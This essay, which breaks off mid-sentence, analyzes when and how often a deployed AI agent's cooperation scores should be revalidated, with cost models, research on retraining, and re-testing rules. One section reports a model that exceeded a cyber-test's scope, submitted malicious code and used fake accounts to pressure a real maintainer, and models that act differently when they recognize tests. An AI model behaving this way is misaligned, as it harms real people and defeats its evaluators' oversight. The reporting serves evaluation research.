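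If the effect of test-game cooperation on deal-keeping shrinks from 50 points to 20, as in the first section's example, the company with a single negotiator can detect the change with only about 180 independent deals from each period. The company would learn nothing about other agents from them, but it may not need to.

Published studies often test too few models to support broad claims. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested eight models and reported that capability does not predict cooperation, with a correlation of 0.16. The 95% interval runs from about −0.61 to 0.78, so the data are compatible with a strong relationship in either direction. Each model played five runs with ten copies of itself, which makes each model's average more precise, but the correlation is still based on only eight data points.

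### The closest evidence on cooperation scores

After measuring how 25 models behaved in games, Affonso stressed the need to test whether their dispositions carry over to ordinary-language dealings with real money at stake. The nearest published attempt is *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026). The researchers had 41 open-weight models play six games about sharing and coordination. They then had teams whose agents all ran on the same model analyze synthetic scientific data and write a report while drawing on a shared budget.

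The most consistent predictor was a game in which players take resources from a common pool to improve their own work. Taking more leaves less for the other group, and the whole system fails if either group falls short. Models that took one standard deviation more than average wrote reports that scored 2 points lower for accuracy, 16 points lower for quality and 23 points lower for completeness, on scales of 0 to 100. These figures control for model size and scores on three capability benchmarks.

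Results from the other games were less consistent. Models that made more effort in a coordination game wrote more accurate but less complete reports. Overuse of a shared resource was associated with much higher quality when measured in one version of a game, and much lower quality when measured in a version that let players punish each other. When two such similar measures have large opposite effects, it is often because a regression can't separate them, so neither estimate is very reliable.

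The count of 3,473 combinations of model and condition that Kumar and colleagues analyzed is also misleading, because a model's game scores are the same in all of its conditions and so vary only across 41 models. They acknowledge this and describe their results as associations rather than causes. However, their prediction equation has no term for whatever else a model's conditions have in common, so it probably understates the uncertainty. It also has 11 predictors that describe the model, which is a lot for 41 models.

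One result shows that a test score can rise without a matching improvement in the conduct it is supposed to predict. Prompting the agents to think about what others believe and want made them more cooperative in the games. In the science task, the same kind of prompt made the reports slightly more complete but did not improve their accuracy or quality. A company that raised its negotiator's score with such a prompt would have no reason to expect more deals to be kept.

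The study supports using games as a quick first screen. One round of all six takes about 1.5 minutes, compared with more than 10 minutes for a single science run. But the criterion was report quality, as graded by an AI judge, and the agents had no opportunity to break a promise to a client. The study also had no time lag, so it can't show how long a score stays useful.

### Do ability tests lose validity with time?

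Psychologists have disagreed for decades about whether a test that predicts how well people do in training also predicts how well they do years later. If it doesn't, employers who calculate the test's benefits from early results will overestimate them.

Hulin and colleagues combined results from 41 articles that followed the same people and reported at least three correlations between an early measure and performance at different times. In 54 sequences, the early measure was an ability test or something similar, and the average correlation fell by 0.15 from the first occasion to the last. With that drop, a test that began with a validity of 0.50 would end with 0.35. In another 23 sequences, the early measure was performance on the task itself, and the correlation fell in every one.

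Barrett, Caldwell and Alexander had suggested in 1985 that such declines could be an artifact of range restriction. If everyone improves at a task until they reach the same ceiling, performance varies less, and correlations fall for the same reason as in the fourth row of this section's first table. When Hulin and colleagues corrected for this and for unreliable measurement of performance, the decline became steeper in most cases, with a median of 0.29.

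That counts against range restriction as the main explanation, though not decisively. Only about a third of the studies reported the standard deviations needed for the correction, and nine in ten did not report reliabilities, so the researchers often had to estimate them. One corrected decline was 1.21, enough to push even a perfect correlation below zero.

Barrett, Alexander and Doverspike (1992), in *The Implications For Personnel-Selection Of Apparent Declines In Predictive Validities Over Time*, criticized the choice of evidence. They pointed out that few of the studies involved real tests and real jobs, and that correlations between repeated performances have limited relevance to hiring. They also objected that the strict inclusion criteria had excluded a large body of data on selection tests.

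The criticism is fair because the studies ranged from experiments of an hour or two, in which people practiced tasks such as tracking a moving target, to records of scientists' output over five decades. An average across such different periods can't give a yearly rate of decline. The review makes a good case that early measures often predict later performance less well as people practice, but it doesn't show that a typical hiring test becomes useless after some number of years.

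The explanations that Hulin and colleagues considered apply only partly to AI. People's abilities may change, or a task may call on different abilities once they have mastered it. An agent with fixed weights and no memory doesn't practice, so neither process would weaken its score's validity. An agent that remembers past negotiations is more like a trainee. Suppliers can also learn how to handle either kind of agent. The company can't use a rate of decay from psychology, but the field's requirement of at least three measurements still applies, because two can't show whether a decline is steady or has stopped.

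### When outcomes arrive late

While the company waits to learn which deals the negotiator kept, it can watch proxies, which are signals that arrive sooner and may correlate with the outcome. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* tested how well proxies can substitute for delayed outcomes, using 590,540 online transactions, 3.5% of them fraudulent.

Its author, Oleg Solozobov, trained a simple fraud classifier on the first 30 days and monitored the next five 30-day periods without using the true labels. The proxies were the distribution of the classifier's scores, the distribution of 52 transaction features and the classifier's uncertainty. Solozobov then introduced three kinds of drift:

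| What changed | Periods in which the proxies reacted |
|---|---|
| Noise in three features | 5 of 5 |
| Noise in three features, and some labels reversed | 5 of 5 |
| A growing share of frauds relabeled as legitimate, features untouched | 0 of 5 |

The result had to be zero because relabeling changed nothing the proxies measured. The recorded fraud rate fell to 0.2% by the last period, so the change affected both how common fraud was and how it related to the features.

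Although the proxies detected input drift perfectly, the experiment does not show how well they would detect a modest change in live data. The noise was 13 times the level that the feature monitor treated as the worst possible. Solozobov also counted a reaction whenever the readings differed from those for an undisturbed copy of the same data, and a real monitor has no such copy.

A separate simulation covered blind periods of 30 to 180 days, in which no outcomes arrive. It gave the available evidence a single rating from 0 to 1 based on completeness, freshness, reliability and representativeness. Without any drift, the rating fell from 0.51 on day 30 to 0.04 on day 180. With the relabeling, it fell from 0.42 to 0.01. A decline is reasonable, but its speed follows from an assumption that freshness halves about every 35 days, so these figures don't measure how long a company's evidence stays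 useful.

Some proxies are closer to the outcome itself. For the negotiator, these could include late deliveries, complaints and requests to renegotiate. Solozobov describes but does not test this kind of signal. Another option, also untested in the paper, is to extrapolate from the earliest outcomes. Suppose that in earlier years 40% of broken deals came to light within two months. If 8 of this spring's 100 deals have failed after two months, the company can expect about 20 failures in total. But if suppliers have begun to report problems faster, so that 60% now come to light in that time, the true total will be about 13. The method therefore replaces one assumption of stability with another, that problems come to light as quickly as before, and the company has to check this against complete outcomes from time to time.

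### When agents recognize the test

A score can also stop predicting behavior in deployment because agents get better at telling tests from real work. Suppose the negotiator cooperates in 90% of the games it recognizes as tests and in 50% of those it takes for real negotiations. If it recognizes half of the games, it scores 70%. The next version recognizes two-thirds of them and still cooperates in 90% of those, but it cooperates in only 30% of the rest. It also scores 70%, even though it cooperates less in negotiations it takes for real.

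The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, faced this problem when it tested whether models would undermine AI safety research. Two newer Anthropic models refused to help with such research much less often than earlier ones had. But AISI could not rule out that they behaved differently because they knew it was a test.

An accident in July 2026 produced more direct evidence. AISI had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI runs such tests under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off (AISI, *Incident Report*). According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. In the most severe case, it submitted malicious code to a software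 project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026).

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations to find out why. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. AISI reports that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person didn't lower the attack rate. Models from other developers showed similar but less prominent problems.

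These results weaken the excuse that a model misbehaved only because it knew it was in a test. If that belief were the cause, telling the model that its target was real should have changed its behavior. This argument isn't conclusive, because a model in a simulation can reasonably doubt such a message. The original incident is harder to dismiss, since the maintainer was real and the model attacked anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues sensibly recommend that evaluators treat misbehavior in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

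Good conduct in a test is harder to interpret. In the replays, newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Both explanations fit the low attack rate in simulations, but they predict different behavior in real work, so records of that work could help settle the disagreement.

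For the negotiator, the engineers can measure the share of games in which each version mentions being tested. If that share rises from 10% to 40% after an update, they shouldn't assume that the old validation applies to the new version, even if it still scores 70%. The share is only a minimum for how often the agent recognizes a test, since it can do so without mentioning it. Comparing the forecasts with ordinary contracts is a better check, because those contracts give the agent little reason to suspect a test. If it mistakes a real supplier for a simulated one, as Mythos 5 did with the maintainer, the damage will show up in the record of kept deals.

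## When is a new validation worth its cost?

A new validation is worth its cost when it is likely enough to reveal a change that the company would act on. Suppose a validation of the negotiating agent costs $20,000, a relevant change happens about once every ten months, and each month of relying on outdated evidence costs $100,000. The company should validate about every two months. With a cheap detector that catches most changes, it can wait about four and a half months between validations, and its total cost falls from $20,000 a month to about $11,500. The calculation is still useful if these figures are far off, but not if the possible loss is catastrophic.

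### The best interval

Let C be the cost of one validation, r the number of relevant changes per month and L the loss from each month of relying on stale evidence. Validating every T months costs C/T a month. A change is equally likely to happen at any time between two validations, so it goes unnoticed for T/2 months on average. The expected total per month is therefore

C/T + rLT/2.

Validating more often raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

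T = √(2C/(rL)).

With C = $20,000, r = 0.1 and L = $100,000, the best interval between validations is √(40,000/10,000), or two months. The company then spends $10,000 a month on validation and expects to lose another $10,000 a month to stale evidence.

These figures are invented but plausible. In the first section's example, a weaker link between test and conduct cut the share of kept deals from 75% to 54%. If the company signs 100 deals a month and each broken one costs it $5,000, the 21 extra failures cost $105,000 a month. Chauvin and colleagues' monitoring suggested 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, or about 0.07 a month. Many of those changes were probably harmless, but the agent's setup and its suppliers can change too.

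The reasoning dates to 1956 work on how often a factory should sample for its control charts. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, apply it to a deployed agent that drifts a little every week instead of changing suddenly. Uncertainty about the agent, measured as variance, grows by q per week, and κ converts that variance into money. The best interval in their model is √(2C/(κq)), the same formula with κq in place of rL.

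Zhang and Esposito estimated q for an AI agent that conducts job interviews for a recruitment firm, using reviewers' scores for 2,611 recordings from March to August 2026. After about five weeks without new scores, the firm could no longer have told whether the agent had changed as much as it did around the software release that affected it most. This estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1 to 21 weeks. They didn't know what an evaluation or a failure cost the firm, so they could not calculate the best time between evaluations. Their data also fit occasional jumps better than steady drift. The agent's overall score moved in a few steps, and the largest came in late May, seven weeks after the last release.

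### Varying the numbers

Because of the square root, the best interval changes less than the numbers behind it.

| Figures | Best interval (months) | Total cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2 | $20,000 |
| Validation costs $80,000 | 4 | $40,000 |
| Validation costs $5,000 | 1 | $10,000 |
| 0.4 changes a month | 1 | $40,000 |
| 0.025 changes a month | 4 | $10,000 |
| Stale evidence costs $400,000 a month | 1 | $40,000 |
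| Stale evidence costs $25,000 a month | 4 | $10,000 |

An estimate of L that is four times too high or too low also raises the total cost by only 25%. If validating every two months would be best, the low estimate leads the company to validate every four months and the high one leads it to validate every month. In either case it pays $25,000 a month instead of $20,000.

The formula assumes that changes are rare, because it counts a separate loss for every change, even when the evidence is already stale. The error is small in the original example, where an exact calculation gives 2.15 months instead of two. But at five relevant changes a month, the formula gives an interval of nine days and a total cost of $141,000 a month, when never validating would cost only $100,000. A validation provides current evidence for 1/r months on average, so it can save at most L/r. At five changes a month that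 is $20,000, which is the price of a validation, so the company should stop relying on the test.

The formula also assumes that a validation always finds a change. If each one finds only 80% of the changes present, the best interval falls to 1.6 months and the total cost rises to about $24,500. A new reviewer can also hide a change in the agent. In Zhang and Esposito's study, a reviewer who joined partway through scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than another reviewer, so the raw scores looked flat even though the agent had improved by about half a standard deviation over the whole period.

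Finally, waiting for results adds to the cost. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the roughly 1,000 runs in one of its evaluations could finish in about a day. The process typically takes at least one to two weeks, because METR often has to restart runs and people check for agents that cheated. In the example, a wait of half a month adds about $5,000 a month, however often the company validates. If the company has to wait three months to see which deals fail, that adds about $30,000 a month, more than all the other costs together. Learning outcomes sooner would then be worth more than validating more often.

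### What agent evaluations cost

Running an agent through a test usually costs hundreds or thousands of dollars. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives prices from June 2026 for three frontier models on five benchmarks, with one pass costing between $64 and $2,270. The Decoder reports that a full run of the Intelligence Index cost $9,940 for Claude Fable 5, twice the cost for Claude Opus 4.8. The index is a set of benchmarks from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

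Broader and more reliable evaluations cost much more. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which ran nine models on nine benchmarks, at about $40,000. Repeating every run eight times to measure reliability would cost about $320,000. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a total of $46,000 for 242 agent evaluations, which are the leaderboard's own runs, including some added later. This total is therefore not independent evidence for the $40,000 figure, although the first article treats it as an independent reproduction.

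The cost of a validation also depends on the model's effort setting. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 used 11 times as many output tokens at its highest effort setting as at its lowest. Testing the negotiator at low effort would therefore be cheaper, but it makes sense only if the negotiator also runs at low effort in actual use.

The leaderboard's 21,730 runs cost an average of $1.84 each. At that price, the 353 games needed to detect a fall in cooperation from 70% to 60% would cost about $650, and a short game probably costs less than a typical benchmark task. Revalidation costs much more than re-measurement because someone has to find out what happened to real deals. If that takes two hours per deal at $55 an hour, following the 180 deals from the previous section costs $19,800, close to the $20,000 in the example.

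Cheaper testing would make more frequent validation worthwhile. Halving C shortens the best interval from 2 months to 1.4 and lowers the total cost by 29%. Shi and colleagues save money by stopping a run once software can predict its outcome. Across three benchmarks, this cut the agents' steps by 13% to 26% and changed their measured success rates by one or two percentage points on average. The method is risky for a test of cooperation because its predictions are based on how earlier agents behaved, and an agent that has newly learned to defect in the final round would look normal until then.

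Other ways to save money mainly help when choosing between agents. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) tested successive halving, which drops weak candidates early and spends the remaining money on strong ones. On one coding benchmark, this method met the study's target for choosing an agent at 6.6% of the cost of testing everything. A company rechecking a single agent has no weak candidates to drop. It could run fewer scenarios, but *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) warns that a partial evaluation can save money while covering the wrong groups of tasks. If the negotiator had become worse only with debtors, a smaller test without debtors would miss the decline.

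### Adding a cheap detector

Suppose the company also runs a detector that costs almost nothing, such as the endpoint checks described earlier. It catches 80% of relevant changes immediately and gives 0.05 false alarms a month, or one every 20 months. The company validates after every alarm. Real changes cause 0.08 alarms a month, so these validations cost (0.08 + 0.05) × $20,000, or $2,600 a month.

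Scheduled validations now need to catch only the 0.02 changes a month that the detector misses. The best interval between them is √(40,000/2,000), or about 4.5 months, and the validations and remaining losses together come to about $8,900 a month. The total is about $11,500 a month, which saves roughly $8,500 a month.

| Policy | Scheduled validation | Total cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule only | Every 2 months | $20,000 |
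| Alarms only, 80% of changes caught | None | About $16,000 |
| Both, 80% of changes caught | Every 4.5 months | About $11,500 |
| Both, 50% of changes caught | Every 2.8 months | About $16,100 |

Relying on alarms alone is worse than combining them with scheduled validations, because a change the alarms miss goes unnoticed until something else sets one off, almost eight months later on average.

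The 80% figure is probably too high for an endpoint check, which misses changes in the agent's own setup and in its suppliers. If those are half of all relevant changes, even a perfect endpoint check catches only half, and most of the saving disappears.

False alarms can also cancel the saving. If each one costs $20,000, the break-even point is about 0.47 a month, or roughly one every two months. This assumes that a validation after a false alarm is wasted, but it would also find any change that the detector had missed. If the company dropped its scheduled validations and relied on those triggered by false alarms instead, it would break even at about 0.8 false alarms a month.

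Replaying the games first is a better response to frequent alarms. If a $650 replay lets the company dismiss nine out of ten false alarms, the cost of 0.47 false alarms a month falls from about $9,500 to $1,250. But the company may also dismiss a true alarm when the agent's score is unchanged but no longer predicts which deals the agent keeps.

### What research on retraining shows

Machine-learning researchers have studied a similar decision, when to retrain a model whose accuracy is declining. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) proposes a method called CARA, which estimates how many extra errors an old model will make on the questions people are asking and weighs them against the resources needed to retrain it, expressed in the same units. For example, if five seconds of computing are worth 150 errors, a five-second retraining must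 prevent more than 150 errors to be worthwhile.

One version of CARA retrains when the estimated loss passes a threshold, another when the accumulated loss does, and a third at fixed intervals. The thresholds and intervals were chosen using early data, then tested on later data against two drift detectors, ADWIN and DDM. Each method's cost was compared with that of the cheapest possible schedule, calculated in hindsight. On electricity prices, averaged over a range of retraining costs, the first version cost 8% more than this ideal, never retraining cost 17% more, and ADWIN cost 286% more, because it retrained 20 times when two or three would have been enough.

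According to the abstract, CARA was also more accurate than the detectors on real data, but in the paper's averages, the detector ADWIN was more accurate than every version of CARA on all three real datasets. CARA's advantage was that it accepted somewhat lower accuracy when the gain from retraining was too small to justify it.

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) went further in *When to retrain a machine learning model* by forecasting the accuracy of both the current model and future retrained ones. Their method retrains if doing so lowers a cautious estimate of the total future cost, one that the actual cost should exceed only 5% of the time. It had the lowest cost on six of seven datasets, and CARA did slightly better on the seventh.

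The results on electricity prices show why a detector needs to take costs into account. ADWIN retrained once on average at both the low retraining cost and one nine times as high, because its rule does not depend on that cost. The forecasting method retrained 2.5 times on average at the low cost and 0.1 times at the high one. At the high retraining cost, its total cost was almost the same as that of a schedule with perfect foresight.

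*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared simple policies under a fixed budget of 5, 10 or 20 retrainings, with a delay before each new model came into use. One policy retrained at regular intervals, another when recent errors passed a threshold, and a third when ADWIN detected drift. The study included 3,933 runs on one artificial and two real datasets. The table shows accuracy on the artificial data after the drift began, for a model that stayed fixed between retrainings.

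| Policy | Sudden drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular intervals | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Regular retraining performed best under sudden and gradual drift. It did worse under recurring drift, but that difference could be due to chance. When the model instead learned a little from every new example, no retraining policy was meaningfully better than never retraining.

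The error threshold did badly because it wasted its budget on false alarms. With a short delay, it used up every retraining before the drift began. ADWIN retrained too rarely, using only 30% of its budget under gradual drift. Delays caused further losses because no policy could start a retraining while another was under way. When the delay was slightly longer than the regular interval, every second retraining was skipped.

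Dasari's conclusion that regular retraining should be the default is too broad. The study's threshold was only 3.2 points above the model's normal error rate, and an average over 200 predictions has a standard error of about 3 points, so frequent false alarms were almost certain. The drift also always came halfway through, when a regular schedule still had about half its budget left. But in Mahadevan and Mathioudakis's tests, the threshold version of CARA clearly beat the regular one on two of the three real datasets. The three studies together suggest that a trigger works better when its designers account for the cost of acting on it.

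Dasari leaves combinations of a schedule and a trigger to future work, so the $11,500 for the combined policy is a calculation that these experiments don't test. Still, the wasted budgets suggest that a company that can afford six validations a year should reserve some for fixed dates, so that a run of false alarms in spring doesn't leave it without any in autumn.

### A validation only buys information

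A validation doesn't change the agent, so it has value only if its result could change what the company does. Retraining, by contrast, can improve a model even if nobody examines the result. Zhang and Esposito prove that, in their model, an evaluation has no value, however accurate it is, if repairs can't depend on its findings.

Suppose an agent that has changed loses $100,000 a month when it works alone. Human review of every deal prevents the loss but costs $40,000 a month. Letting the agent work alone is cheaper on average if the chance that it has changed is below 40%, and review is cheaper if the chance is higher. The table shows how much a perfect validation would save for each month in which the company uses the result.

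| Chance that the agent has changed | Choice without a validation | Value of a perfect validation per month |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Let it work alone | $3,000 |
| 18% | Let it work alone | $10,800 |
| 40% | Either | $24,000 |
| 70% | Review every deal | $12,000 |
| 90% | Review every deal | $4,000 |

A validation is worth most when the company is undecided about adding the review. If the chance is 90%, the company should add the review without waiting for proof. The original example gives an 18% chance two months after a validation.

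An imperfect validation can be worth nothing. Suppose it detects 80% of changes and wrongly reports a change in 10% of unchanged agents. If the chance of a change was 5% beforehand, a reported change raises that chance to only about 30%. This is below the 40% needed to stop letting the agent work alone, so the company would make the same decision whatever the result.

This also affects how to estimate L. In the original example, the company could avoid the whole $100,000 at no cost, perhaps by returning to an earlier version of the agent. If the only remedy is the $40,000 review, a validation can save at most $60,000 a month, and the best interval lengthens from 2 months to 2.6.

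The recruitment firm in Zhang and Esposito's study may have had more information than it could use. It received new scores about every two weeks but released only three relevant changes to its live agent in five months. The researchers see this as a sign that repairs were scarcer than information, though the firm may simply have preferred to bundle its changes. The firm had a clearer opportunity to use scores from tests before release. Reviewers' ratings of an experimental version fell from 8.5 out of 10 to 3.9, and the fault never reached the live agent, though the records don't show whether the ratings were the reason.

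### When the loss is unknown or catastrophic

A rough estimate of L is enough to choose a reasonable interval. If the company knows only that L is between $30,000 and $300,000 a month, validating every two months costs at most 19% more than the best interval would.

The formula is much less useful when a changed agent could do irreversible harm, such as leaking every client's data. Nobody can reliably estimate the average loss from events that have never happened, and an average is of little use to a company that one event would bankrupt. The company can instead set a limit on how long a change may go undetected. If the limit is one month and a validation takes two weeks, a new one must start every two weeks, which costs $40,000 a month.

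Such a limit still implies a dollar value for L. With no delay in results, validating every month would be optimal if L were $400,000. If the managers think the true figure is far higher, their limit is too loose.

A company can also start from the risk it will accept. Suppose a changed agent has a 1% chance per month of causing a disaster. With validation every two months, the risk is about 1.2% a year. Reducing it to 0.1% would require validation every five days, at $120,000 a month. At that price, the company would do better to remove the agent's access to client data.

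Scheduled retests don't help if the harm occurs within an hour of the change. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that monitoring can't replace evidence from before deployment, because letting a high-stakes system cause harm to learn whether it is safe only shifts the burden of uncertainty elsewhere. The paper recommends more extensive retesting when the stakes are higher, users know less about the change, or the evidence has to support a broader claim. For the negotiator, an unexplained model update before a round of million-dollar contracts would justify a full validation, while a documented correction to one sentence of its prompt might need only a replay of the games.

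### Using the agent while a validation runs

The company also has to decide what the agent may do until the results arrive. In *The AI Evaluability Gap*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) propose setting the confidence required for each decision in advance, and requiring more when the stakes are higher. When the evidence falls short, an organization can gather more, postpone the decision or add compensating controls. They don't say what the levels should be, but one can be calculated from the example's figures.

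With the cheap detector, 0.08 of the 0.13 alarms a month are real, so when an alarm sounds, there is about a 62% chance that the agent has changed. Letting the agent work alone would then cost an expected $62,000 a month, compared with $40,000 for human review, so the company should add the review as soon as the alarm sounds. At a scheduled validation after 4.5 months without an alarm, the chance of an undetected change is only about 9%, and the agent can keep working as usual. With 0.47 false alarms a month, however, only about 15% of alarms are real, and restricting the agent after each one would cost more than it saved.

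A restriction doesn't automatically make the agent safe. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, treats every intervention as a new claim that needs its own evidence, even cutting an agent's permissions or adding human review. Human review might not help, for instance, if busy reviewers approve almost every deal. The framework also requires limits on an agent's authority to be enforced outside the model, so a line in the prompt telling the negotiator not to sign large contracts wouldn't count.

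Restrictions can also spoil the validation. If people correct the agent's deals before signing them, the share of deals kept no longer measures what the agent would do alone. The company could let the agent continue alone on small contracts, but the results might not apply to large ones. It could also have the agent draft terms for large contracts while a person negotiates them, which would show what the agent proposes but not whether it would keep the deals it made.

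### Who pays

A company that considers only its own losses will validate too rarely. Suppose an AI negotiator whose behavior has changed costs the company $100,000 a month and its clients and suppliers another $300,000. Validating every two months minimizes the company's own costs, but validating monthly minimizes the total for all parties. Moving to monthly validation would cost the company an extra $5,000 a month and save the others $15,000 a month. Clients could demand monthly validation in their contracts, and a law could require it where the people at risk have no contract.

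Developers create some of these costs for their customers by changing models without notice. If the company learned of every relevant change immediately, it could validate only when needed, which would cost an average of 0.1 × $20,000, or $2,000 a month instead of $20,000. Notice is much less useful if the developer doesn't explain which changes matter. If the developer announced an unexplained update every month and the company validated after each one, the company would again pay $20,000 a month.

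Sharing results would also cut costs. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes how a developer, an academic group and an auditor can each pay for nearly the same test because nobody publishes the detailed results in a reusable form. Fifty companies that use the same model could share the results of one set of cooperation games. Each company would still have to check whether the scores predict which deals its own agents keep, which is the expensive part.

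The price of evaluation also limits who can check a developer's claims. The same article puts the cost of a three-run comparison of six models on PaperBench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, at more than $150,000. It reports that academic groups, journalists and even government AI safety institutes now run out of money before they reach the technical limits of what they can test.

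## Which re-testing schedules do laws and developers already use?

Most existing rules tie re-testing to the calendar or to an event such as a new release. Developers that follow the EU's code of practice update their risk reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Anthropic reports every three to six months, and Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. None of these rules requires re-testing when a disposition has measurably drifted, or checking against new outcomes that a test still predicts conduct. US rules for AI medical devices are more developed. The maker states in advance which changes it will make and which tests each change must pass.

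### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Developers can meet these duties by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

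The code's re-testing rules are in its chapter on safety and security, available in full as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Before releasing a model, a developer must send the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. Systemic risks are large-scale harms, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. The report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold.

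The developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation. The code gives five examples:

- One of the listed conditions has come true.
- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances (such as its access to tools) have changed materially.
- People are using the model in materially different ways.
- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
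- New developments have undermined the evaluations, for example by weakening their external validity, meaning how well results reflect behavior outside the test.

If the developer changes the model deliberately, it must finish the update before releasing the change. Otherwise, it has "a reasonable amount of time". An update requires a full risk assessment, but the developer may reuse any parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate.

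The six-month rule applies in addition to these triggers, but only to a developer's most capable models. It doesn't apply if the model hasn't changed since the last report, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one the developer has already assessed. The code doesn't specify how small a change the developer must be able to detect before it can call a model unchanged, though it mentions sample size and statistical power as signs of a sound evaluation.

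A model counts as similarly safe only if it scores no higher than the earlier one on short benchmarks of general and risk-related capabilities, apart from negligible or harmless differences. The developer must also foresee no materially different route to harm, and know of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. If the earlier model no longer qualifies as a safe reference, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

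This shortcut suits capabilities better than dispositions. It requires a benchmark for capabilities, but for propensities it requires only that the developer know of no worrying difference. A developer that hasn't measured a propensity won't know of any such difference. Similar skill is also poor evidence of similar dispositions, as Affonso's games showed.

### High-risk systems under the AI Act

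A separate part of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education and access to essential services. An agent that interviews job applicants, like the one Zhang and Esposito studied, would probably count as high-risk, but one that negotiates supply contracts probably would not.

Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release. According to the advice site Compliance Kit, providers must collect and analyze performance data, incidents and complaints under a written plan. The article sets no interval for repeating a test, but a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, which checks whether the system complies with the law.

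Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that in July 2026 the EU postponed the main requirements to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. But Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, lists the monitoring duty as applying to AI in regulated products since August 2, 2026. It is hard to see how that would work, because the postponed sections include the rules that define a high-risk system.

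Systems put on the market before the new dates do not have to meet the requirements until their design changes significantly. This gives providers a reason to avoid significant design changes, even ones that would make a system safer.

### How developers changed their own commitments

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required new evaluations every three months. The company later disclosed that it had finished one round three days late. It extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work, having found that the shorter interval led teams to test often instead of thoroughly. Anthropic (2026) logs such changes.

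Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called for a comprehensive assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Effective compute is a measure of training that combines computing power with better methods. Anthropic based the six-month limit on calendar time because it had no more precise way to measure the effect of those improvements.

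Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and removed the fourfold step. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than any it has already analyzed. For an internal model that poses significantly greater risks, it has 30 days to publish one.

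Each Anthropic risk report describes the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so its information can be about seven months old when the next report appears. The chief executive and a designated officer normally decide whether the assessment is adequate. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

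OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both replaced fixed triggers for re-testing with criteria that require judgment. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. DeepMind's, from May 2024, aimed for new evaluations at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists newer versions, from April 2025 for OpenAI and September 2025 for DeepMind. OpenAI's covers new frontier models and any change in deployment that makes an earlier report no longer reasonably applicable. DeepMind's requires a further assessment if a later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

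The old numbers were easier for outsiders to understand, but they would not have protected the company with the negotiating agent. They tracked capability, and an update can make a model less cooperative or more sycophantic without making it more capable.

### The Illinois audits

Illinois law requires large developers of frontier models to review their safety frameworks at least once a year and to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified model, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying as large, whichever is later, a developer must also hire an independent auditor every year. California and New York have similar laws, and DLA Piper (2026) identifies the audit requirement as the main difference.

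The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and has adequate internal controls, which is different from repeating the tests. A developer that faithfully ran an outdated evaluation might pass, unless its own framework required it to check whether the evaluation was still valid.

### Approving changes in advance

A maker that significantly changes a medical device authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally needs a new authorization, which is impractical for software that improves with every retraining. In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The maker can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again.

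The FDA's guidance of December 2024 recommends three parts:

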